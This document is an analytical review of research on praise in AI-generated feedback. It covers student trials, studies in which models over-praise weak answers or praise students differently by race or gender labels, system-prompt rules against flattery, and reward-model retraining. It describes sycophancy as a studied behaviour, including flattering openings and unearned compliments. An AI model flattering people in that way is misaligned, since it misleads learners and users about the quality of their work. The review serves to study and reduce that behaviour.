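Students often rate feedback from language models highly. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) reviews research on feedback from people and machines. It describes a randomized trial by Meyer and colleagues in which students revised an essay with either a model's feedback or only a general instruction to revise. The table gives the advantage of the model's feedback in standard deviations.

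| Outcome | Advantage of the model's feedback |
|---|---|
| Rated usefulness of the feedback | 1.19 |
| Motivation for future writing tasks | 0.36 |
| Positive emotions | 0.34 |
| Quality of the revised essay | 0.19 |
| Quality of a new essay | 0.13, not statistically clear |

The students' opinion of the feedback improved about six times as much as their essays did. The gains in motivation could still matter over a longer period, since a student who wants to write again will get more practice.

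Other studies also found that good ratings or better revisions didn't necessarily mean more learning. In *LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions* (2026), students found a model's feedback clearer, more motivating and more satisfying than an educator's, but learned about the same amount from both. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), final drafts were about 5% better with AI-assisted feedback than with feedback from people alone, but there was no clear difference on a later test. *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (2025) reports small gains that depended on students' tendency to seek help.

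None of these results shows what the praise contributed, because the kinds of feedback also differed in other ways. *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback* (2026) comes a little closer. It compared two forms of AI feedback and asked students how encouraging each one felt, but it varied whether the feedback came in layers, not the amount of praise. No published randomized trial appears to have varied only the praise in AI feedback.

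Such a trial would need to separate approval from information. Researchers could give students who answered 45 one of four comments:

| | No compliment | Compliment |
|---|---|---|
| Correction only | "The average is 40, not 45." | "Good effort! The average is 40, not 45." |
| Correction and explanation | "The average is 40, not 45. You gave both legs equal weight, but the slow one takes twice as long." | "Good effort! The average is 40, not 45. You gave both legs equal weight, but the slow one takes twice as long." |

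The students would then solve new problems without help. Comparing their results across the columns would show the effect of the compliment, and comparing them across the rows would show that of the explanation. In Meyer and colleagues' trial, the model's entire feedback improved revisions by 0.19 standard deviations. If a compliment alone had an effect that large, researchers would need about 870 students for an 80% chance of detecting it. Its effect is probably smaller, so the trial should include more students.

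### Praise for weak answers

In *Beyond Score Accuracy*, Zhao, Jiao and Xu (2026) examined whether weak answers receive less praise. They used 3,041 answers to 50 computer science questions from real assessments at a Spanish university. An instructor had graded each answer from 0 to 10 and commented on it. Three models (DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) also graded and commented on every answer. The models saw the question and the instructor's ideal answer, but not the instructor's grade.

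The researchers used characteristic phrases to detect praise, misconceptions and suggestions, and VADER to score sentiment. The weakest answers in the table are those the instructor graded from 0 to 2.

| | Instructor, all answers | Models, all answers | Instructor, weakest answers | Models, weakest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments with praise | 63.7% | 78–87% | 22.6% | 47–57% |
| Comments that name a misconception | 15.0% | 5–7% | 31.5% | 5–7% |
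| Comments with a suggestion | 15.8% | 75–92% | 3.3% | 60–77% |
| Average sentiment (−1 to 1) | 0.14 | 0.37 to 0.40 | −0.07 | 0.17 to 0.26 |

Zhao and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they call the models' tone uniformly positive. The models praised weak answers less often than answers in general, and their comments on weak answers were less positive overall. But they adjusted much less than the instructor did, and about half of their comments on the weakest answers still contained praise.

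DeepSeek's grades were on average 0.55 points lower than the instructor's, yet 83.5% of its comments contained praise. A model can evidently give a poor answer a low mark and still compliment the student, so overestimating students' work does not fully explain the praise.

Students use the tone of feedback to judge how serious a fault is. Suppose two students are asked for the average speed of a trip with two legs. One gets the right number but leaves out the units, and the other averages the two speeds. A model might write "Good work! You could improve your answer by adding the units" to the first, and "Good work! You could improve your answer by considering how long each leg takes" to the second. Both suggestions sound minor, but the second student's method is wrong. A tutor who wrote "This method doesn't work, because the two legs take different times" would make it clear that the student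 has to start again.

A grade can supply some of the missing information, since a student who gets 1 out of 10 knows that the work has serious faults. But the grade doesn't show which fault matters most, and a student who asks a chatbot about a draft may not get a grade.

The study used answers from only one software engineering course and tested only inexpensive models, so newer or larger ones may do better. Its phrase search counted the word "correctly" as a sign of praise, so it could mistake "You did not correctly explain the test" for a compliment. Even a real compliment on a weak answer may be deserved if it concerns the one part the student got right.

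The instructor's comments averaged 59 words, and the models' averaged 23 to 28. The extra room may partly explain why the instructor discussed misconceptions more often. It can't explain why the instructor praised less often, since longer comments also have more room for praise. However, the models suggested improvements for most of the weakest answers, and the instructor almost never did. Zhao and colleagues consider those suggestions generic, but even a generic suggestion may help a student who would otherwise get none.

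Two other studies show how much the results depend on the set-up. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models' Educational Feedback in Higher Education*, Agostini and Picasso (2026) asked seven models from 2024 to assess 35 lesson plans by groups of trainee teachers. The instructions asked for impartial assessment and didn't mention praise, but every comment contained some. Depending on the model, only 0–14% of the comments corrected an error, though most criticised the approach and nearly all gave specific advice. GPT-4o, one of the seven, also coded the comments. Agostini and Picasso judge the feedback well formed, but under their framework, praise is a merit whether or not the work deserves it.

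Praise matched performance more closely in a study by Herklotz and colleagues, in which GPT-4 commented on 70 students' answers in a mock statistics exam at the University of Munich. Brief praise such as "Good job!" appeared in 68% of the coded comments, and much more often for full marks than for none. It made up only 3% of the text, so it took very little space from the explanations. The platform's system prompt instructed the model to use positive, motivating language consistently, so this was not default praise. In a later survey, 93% of the students who had taken the exam found the feedback useful, although about 7% of all the comments contained errors.

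### The same essay from a different student

Models may also praise the same work differently depending on how the prompt describes the student. Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, gave four models 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders and asked for comments to help the students revise. They then repeated the request, adding one sentence about the student, such as "The student is female" or "The student is unmotivated to succeed in this class".

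The models gave more praise and less constructive criticism to students labeled as Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or having a learning disability. "Love" appeared disproportionately in comments to girls, as in "I love your confidence in expressing your opinion!", and "powerful" was distinctive of comments to Black students. Comments to white students focused more on evidence, claims and unclear sentences. Research has found a similar bias in some teachers, who praise minority students too much and hold back criticism for fear of seeming racist.

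For students labelled as low achievers, by contrast, the models used words such as "great", "compelling" and "excellent" less often and concentrated their comments on spelling and grammar. By the excess-praise score, a weak student deserves more praise than a strong one for the same essay, but the models gave weak students less. There is no good reason to change the amount of praise based on labels such as race.

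Extra praise leaves students worse off if it replaces criticism that would have improved the essay. It may also go to the students it is most likely to harm. *On feeding those hungry for praise* argues that adults tend to praise children with low self-esteem the most, and that some forms of praise can backfire especially with those children. However, the form most suspected of backfiring in that paper is person praise, whereas a typical comment to the "unmotivated" students, "I love this example!", praised the work.

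Tan and colleagues compared how often particular words appeared and then read examples in context, so their results show a consistent shift in language but not how many more compliments each group received. The models they tested were fairly old, and the labels were unusually blunt. When the researchers gave the models only a name, such as Lakisha or Juan, the effects were smaller and less consistent. The risk is greatest for school software that passes a student's profile to the model.

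### What writing tutors want from praise

Many people who teach writing want AI feedback to include praise, as long as it is specific. Liu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought*, interviewed ten tutors from university writing centres. Half of them said they use compliments and encouraging language to build students' confidence. One tutor reassures students who write in a second language, or who feel like impostors, that their writing is already strong.

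The researchers then built Writor, a tool based on GPT-4.1 mini that comments on a draft without rewriting it. It initially shows up to three compliments and five criticisms, each linked to a passage. Even if every draft receives three compliments, their content can still show the writer what to keep. Two of the researchers checked 36 compliments and judged 33 to be specific to the passage.

Thirty writing instructors, tutors and AI researchers tried the tool. Among six measures of quality, they rated the balance of praise and criticism highest, at 3.84 out of 5, and specificity lowest. One liked that the tool explained what was good about a passage instead of just saying "great job". They rated overall helpfulness only 3.00, so they did not find the pleasant, well-balanced feedback especially useful.

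The reviewers' approval is good evidence that Writor's praise fits what writing tutors try to do. It is weaker evidence of how the praise affects students, because no students took part as learners. Also, 22 of the 30 reviewers used a sample text written by somebody else, so they had no draft of their own to be praised for or to improve.

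## How the default can be lowered, and what that costs

Users can ask a chatbot to leave out compliments, operators can forbid them in a system prompt, and developers can train a model to write fewer. Researchers have tested most of these methods by measuring agreement or overall sycophancy, and have rarely counted compliments before and after.

### What users can do

Some chatbots let users save requests about tone. Claude has a field for personal preferences and a separate setting for writing style, according to the system prompt that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 5 in November 2026 (*Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5*). A user could save "Don't compliment me or my questions" there. No published test appears to show how well such a request works. In the audit by Nepal and colleagues, GPT-4o kept praising people despite instructions not to flatter them, but the audit doesn't show how often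 it would have praised them without those instructions.

Users can also change how they phrase their prompts. For *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 questions without a settled answer, such as whether pineapple is an acceptable pizza topping in Italian cuisine. They turned each question into ten statements, ranging from a bare assertion to "I am convinced that…". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to every version. Two model judges rated each answer from 0 to 3 on five aspects of sycophancy, including flattery, for a total of up to 15.

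Answers to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy. Answers to statements scored higher, and their scores rose with the certainty the user expressed. The researchers then tried several instructions on the statements. The table shows the odds, implied by their estimates, that an answer exceeds any given score.

| What the model had to do | Odds, compared with no remedy |
|---|---|
| Repeat the user's statement and respond to it | 1 |
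| Repeat it and respond "without being sycophantic" | 0.54 |
| Turn it into a question and answer that | 0.38 |
| Answer a question that another model had made from it | 0.19 |

Turning statements into questions clearly worked better than forbidding sycophancy. But flattery contributes at most 3 of the 15 points, and the estimates cover only the total score, so the improvement could come from less agreement, with little change in compliments. The answers also weren't very sycophantic to begin with, since the median score was 1.

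The advice to ask questions does little for someone with a cold radiator, who has already asked one and may get "Great question" because of it. A student can't turn an essay into a question, and adding one can backfire, since "What do you think?" increased unwarranted praise in the tests by Vennemeyer and colleagues. This is compatible with the result from Dubois and colleagues, who removed the user's opinion from the message, whereas Vennemeyer and colleagues left the user's work in place and asked for a verdict on it. A student might do better to ask for the essay's most serious fault, though nobody appears to have tested this.

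### What operators can forbid

Anthropic has tried to control praise through Claude's system prompts. In July 2024, it told Claude to avoid "unnecessary affirmations or filler phrases" such as "Great!", according to Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes*. It introduced a stricter rule with the Claude 4 models in 2025. Under the August version, published in Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4* (2025), Claude must never begin by calling a question, idea or observation good, great, fascinating or anything else positive, and instead "skips the flattery and responds directly."

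*Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions* (2025) interprets the rule as a stopgap. In this reading, OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o came too late for Anthropic to train the new Claude models against flattery, so the company added an instruction to the prompt instead. The timing fits this explanation, but it is a commentator's inference.

The rule no longer appears in Anthropic's recent published prompts, including the Opus 5 prompt of 9 November 2026 and the section on tone in *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Both call for a warm tone and honest, constructive pushback. *Evolution of Claude's System Prompts* dates the removal to September 2025 for the Sonnet models and November 2025 for Opus, but an AI agent wrote that history, and the blogger who posted it had not checked most of the findings. The rule could also survive in unpublished prompts. According to Anthropic's *System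 prompts*, the company publishes one version of the prompt for each current model, and it uses that version in some chats with web search turned off. Its prompt updates do not apply to developers who use Claude through the API, the interface for building products on the model.

Anthropic may have removed the rule because training had made it unnecessary, or because it no longer objected to such openings. It still uses prompts to suppress verbal habits, since both recent prompts tell Claude to avoid "genuinely" and "honestly". Training had not removed praise in general, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 still praised users often in the tests by Vennemeyer and colleagues, but those tests didn't cover bare questions.

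The old rule applied only to the opening of a response. In the radiator answer, it would have removed "Great question!" but not the later line about being right to try the repair. It would also have stopped Claude from opening with "That's an excellent idea" even when the idea was excellent. A broader instruction in the same prompt told Claude to evaluate ideas critically "rather than automatically agreeing or praising them". OpenAI's emergency instruction for GPT-4o was also broad. According to Willison, it told the model to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery", which left the model to decide which praise was grounded.

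A broad instruction covers more kinds of praise but is harder for a model to follow. In the audit by Nepal and colleagues, GPT-4o followed a length limit. A ban on certain opening words is almost as easy to check, so operators can probably enforce it more reliably than a request for proportionate praise.

Instructions against agreement have similar problems. *SWAY* (2026) tests how far models shift their answers when a question presupposes one side of a debate. A direct instruction not to be sycophantic helped some models but left others unchanged or made them worse, and it helped least when the user sounded most committed. Having the models consider other ways the user might have framed the question brought the shift close to zero in most of them. Claude Haiku overcorrected and leaned against users who expressed medium or high commitment.

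### Retraining the reward model

Developers can change the scores that shape a model's habits during training. Earlier work focused on models' tendency to agree with users. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) describes fine-tuning models on artificial examples so that they stop following a user's wrong opinion. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* describes finding markers of sycophancy inside a reward model and subtracting a penalty for them from the reward.

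Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct reward models' taste for five surface features, including flattery. For flattery, the method works like this:

1. Take pairs of answers in which one is already marked as better, and pick out those where neither answer flatters the user.
2. Have GPT-4o rewrite the worse answer to add flattery.
3. Make a new pair in which the original better answer beats the flattering version of the worse one.
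4. Add ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, and fine-tune the reward model on the whole set.

They then measured how often the reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges.

| Feature | Change in disagreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
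| Average | −6.9 |

Average disagreement between the reward models and people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but disagreement over flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this overcorrection, because the models already chose the flattering answer less often than people did.

The increase is weak evidence that the method did harm, because it amounts to only about four pairs in every hundred and the human judges were close to evenly split on flattery. It is also not obvious that a reward model should match human preferences, since someone who thinks raters are too fond of flattery would want the model to reward it less than they do. But the fall in the average can't be cited as a success against flattery, because none of the fall came from flattery.

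Even a perfect version of this method would teach a reward model to score all flattery lower, because the added flattery is always in the worse answer. The rewrites also mix compliments with agreement. To teach a model when praise is appropriate, developers would need pairs that differ only in a compliment. They would mark the version without "This is a strong draft" as better for a weak essay, and could mark the version with it as better for a strong one. Bharadwaj and colleagues also did not train a chat model with their reward models, so it is unknown how much less a chat model would flatter. In the earlier example, a score difference of 0.2 could change a model's odds of praising 55-fold, so it would be easy to reduce praise too much.

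Developers can instead change the language model itself, either by steering its internal state or by fine-tuning it on answers written in a cold style. Steering has the most direct evidence of changing praise.

### What developers say they want, and what they test

OpenAI's stated aim is close to the view of praise as distortion. In its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI asks for "a firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode*. OpenAI published that wording before it released the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, so written guidance was evidently not enough to prevent flattery. In March 2026 the company introduced tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). The Model Spec covers honesty, safety,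 personality, style and much else, so a good overall result would be weak evidence about how the models use compliments.

Anthropic's standard is more specific about praise. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study of 37,657 conversations, Anthropic judged sycophancy partly by whether praise was proportionate to the merit of ideas.

Anthropic used the results to focus training on relationship advice, where sycophantic conversations were most numerous, although the rate was higher for spirituality. Claude repeatedly helped people read romantic intent into ordinary friendliness. To test newer models, the company gave them real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic and graded what they wrote next. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview were significantly less sycophantic than their predecessors. This test is demanding because the new model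 has to break from the sycophancy already in the conversation. But a model could pass it by pushing back more while complimenting people as often as before.

None of these tests appears to score praise separately, and a combined score can stay the same when praise changes. On the 15-point scale from Dubois and colleagues, for example, an update that adds one point of flattery and removes one point of excessive agreement leaves the total unchanged. OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 became no more sycophantic when it gained "Good question" could therefore be true even if praise increased a lot.

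Developers could publish how often their models praise good, average and poor contributions, with a separate figure for each, and how often plain how-to answers open with a compliment. The first three figures would show whether praise follows quality, and the last would show how common opening compliments are when there is nothing to assess.

### What less praise could cost

Some users would miss the friendliness. Participants in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* were less satisfied with an accuracy-first assistant, and many ChatGPT users found GPT-5 cold. Neither case shows the effect of removing compliments alone, because the assistants' manner also differed in other ways. When Sun and Wang varied compliments, along with some formality, participants barely noticed a difference in warmth. This suggests a developer could remove many compliments before most people missed them, at least in short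 conversations about an impersonal topic.

Other users would be relieved to get less praise. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy* on OpenAI's forum, the developer who complained about "Great question!" had grown attached to GPT-5's earlier manner and said its "clinical aspect" had been transformative for their work. Another liked the new style but hoped that fixed versions of the model would stay stable. A change to the default in either direction causes problems for operators who have built a product around one tone.

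A novice who gets four corrections and no encouragement may give up. This risk is hard to assess because no trial has removed only the praise from AI feedback and counted how many learners stopped. Dubois and colleagues warn of a similar risk in emotional conversations, where aggressive measures against sycophancy could make a model seem less empathetic. They recommend exceptions for settings where people explicitly want reassurance.

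Overcorrection is a better-documented risk. After one remedy, Claude Haiku began to lean against users who had committed to a position. A model overcorrected for praise would similarly find fault with good work to appear independent. The excess-praise score ignores missing praise, so training a model to minimise it would teach the model that leaving out praise is always safe.

Adding a penalty for too little praise is the natural fix, but the published parameters set implausibly high praise targets for the best work, so the penalty would train a model to praise too much. Researchers would first have to ask annotators which answers praise too little, then refit the formula.

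Norms of praise also differ between cultures, so neither a lower default nor the single warm tone in the published Opus 5 prompt suits everyone. Developers could vary the default by language, but people who share a language often differ about praise too.

### Three policies

Developers could make answers plain by default, keep them warm but let users turn the praise off, or allow praise only when it is specific and earned. The table shows what a model might write under each policy.

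| Policy | Radiator question | Weak essay | Strong essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain by default | "Turn the heating off." | "The second paragraph gives no evidence for its claim." | "Cut the last paragraph, which repeats the first." |
| Warm by default, with a switch | "Great question! Turn the heating off." | "Lovely start! You could add some evidence to the second paragraph." | "Lovely work! You could cut the last paragraph." |
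| Only specific and earned praise | "Turn the heating off." | "The second paragraph gives no evidence for its claim. Your opening example does show who would pay the tax." | "You answer the strongest objection with figures. Cut the last paragraph, which repeats the first." |

A plain default is the easiest to enforce, because a ban on compliments requires no judgement of quality. It can still allow warmth. Anthropic's August 2025 prompt banned opening compliments but asked for a warm, empathetic tone in casual conversation. People who see praise as distortion should like this policy for how-to answers but have reservations about it for feedback, because the writer of the strong essay in the table learns what to cut but not that the rest is good. A plain policy therefore needs an exception for readers who want an overall assessment.

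People who see praise as a harmless courtesy have the most reason to prefer the switch, because it leaves compliments to the reader's taste. People who see praise as encouragement may also like it, because beginners get support without having to ask. The objection is that readers who believe "Lovely start!" have no reason to look for the setting, so the switch mainly protects readers who already discount the praise. Making the model warm could also affect its accuracy, depending on the method. Given the results of Isley and colleagues, writing the answer first and adjusting its tone afterwards seems safer.

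Allowing only specific, earned praise comes closest to what writing tutors recommend, and it gives people worried about distortion the information that a plain policy can omit. But this policy depends on the model's ability to tell good work from bad, which praising less often does not improve. In the earlier example, a draft the model praised had a 51% chance of being strong. If the model praised strong and weak drafts half as often, that chance would still be 51%. The remaining compliments would be no more informative, though readers who take praise at face value would benefit because half as many weak drafts would receive it.

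It is also easier for a model to make praise specific than to make it accurate. Writor's compliments nearly always referred to a particular passage, but the tool was designed to offer up to three on any draft. A model told to praise only specific things may find one in every essay. The policy is more promising in subjects where the model can check the work, such as chemistry, than in moral argument, where unwarranted praise is much more common.

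The hardest case for this policy is a beginner whose work has nothing in it that deserves praise. Someone who values praise as encouragement would want the model to find something kind to say anyway. The model could instead be warm without evaluating the work, for example by saying "Send me your next attempt and we'll go through it together". No trial has yet tested whether this keeps beginners working as well as "Lovely start!" does.
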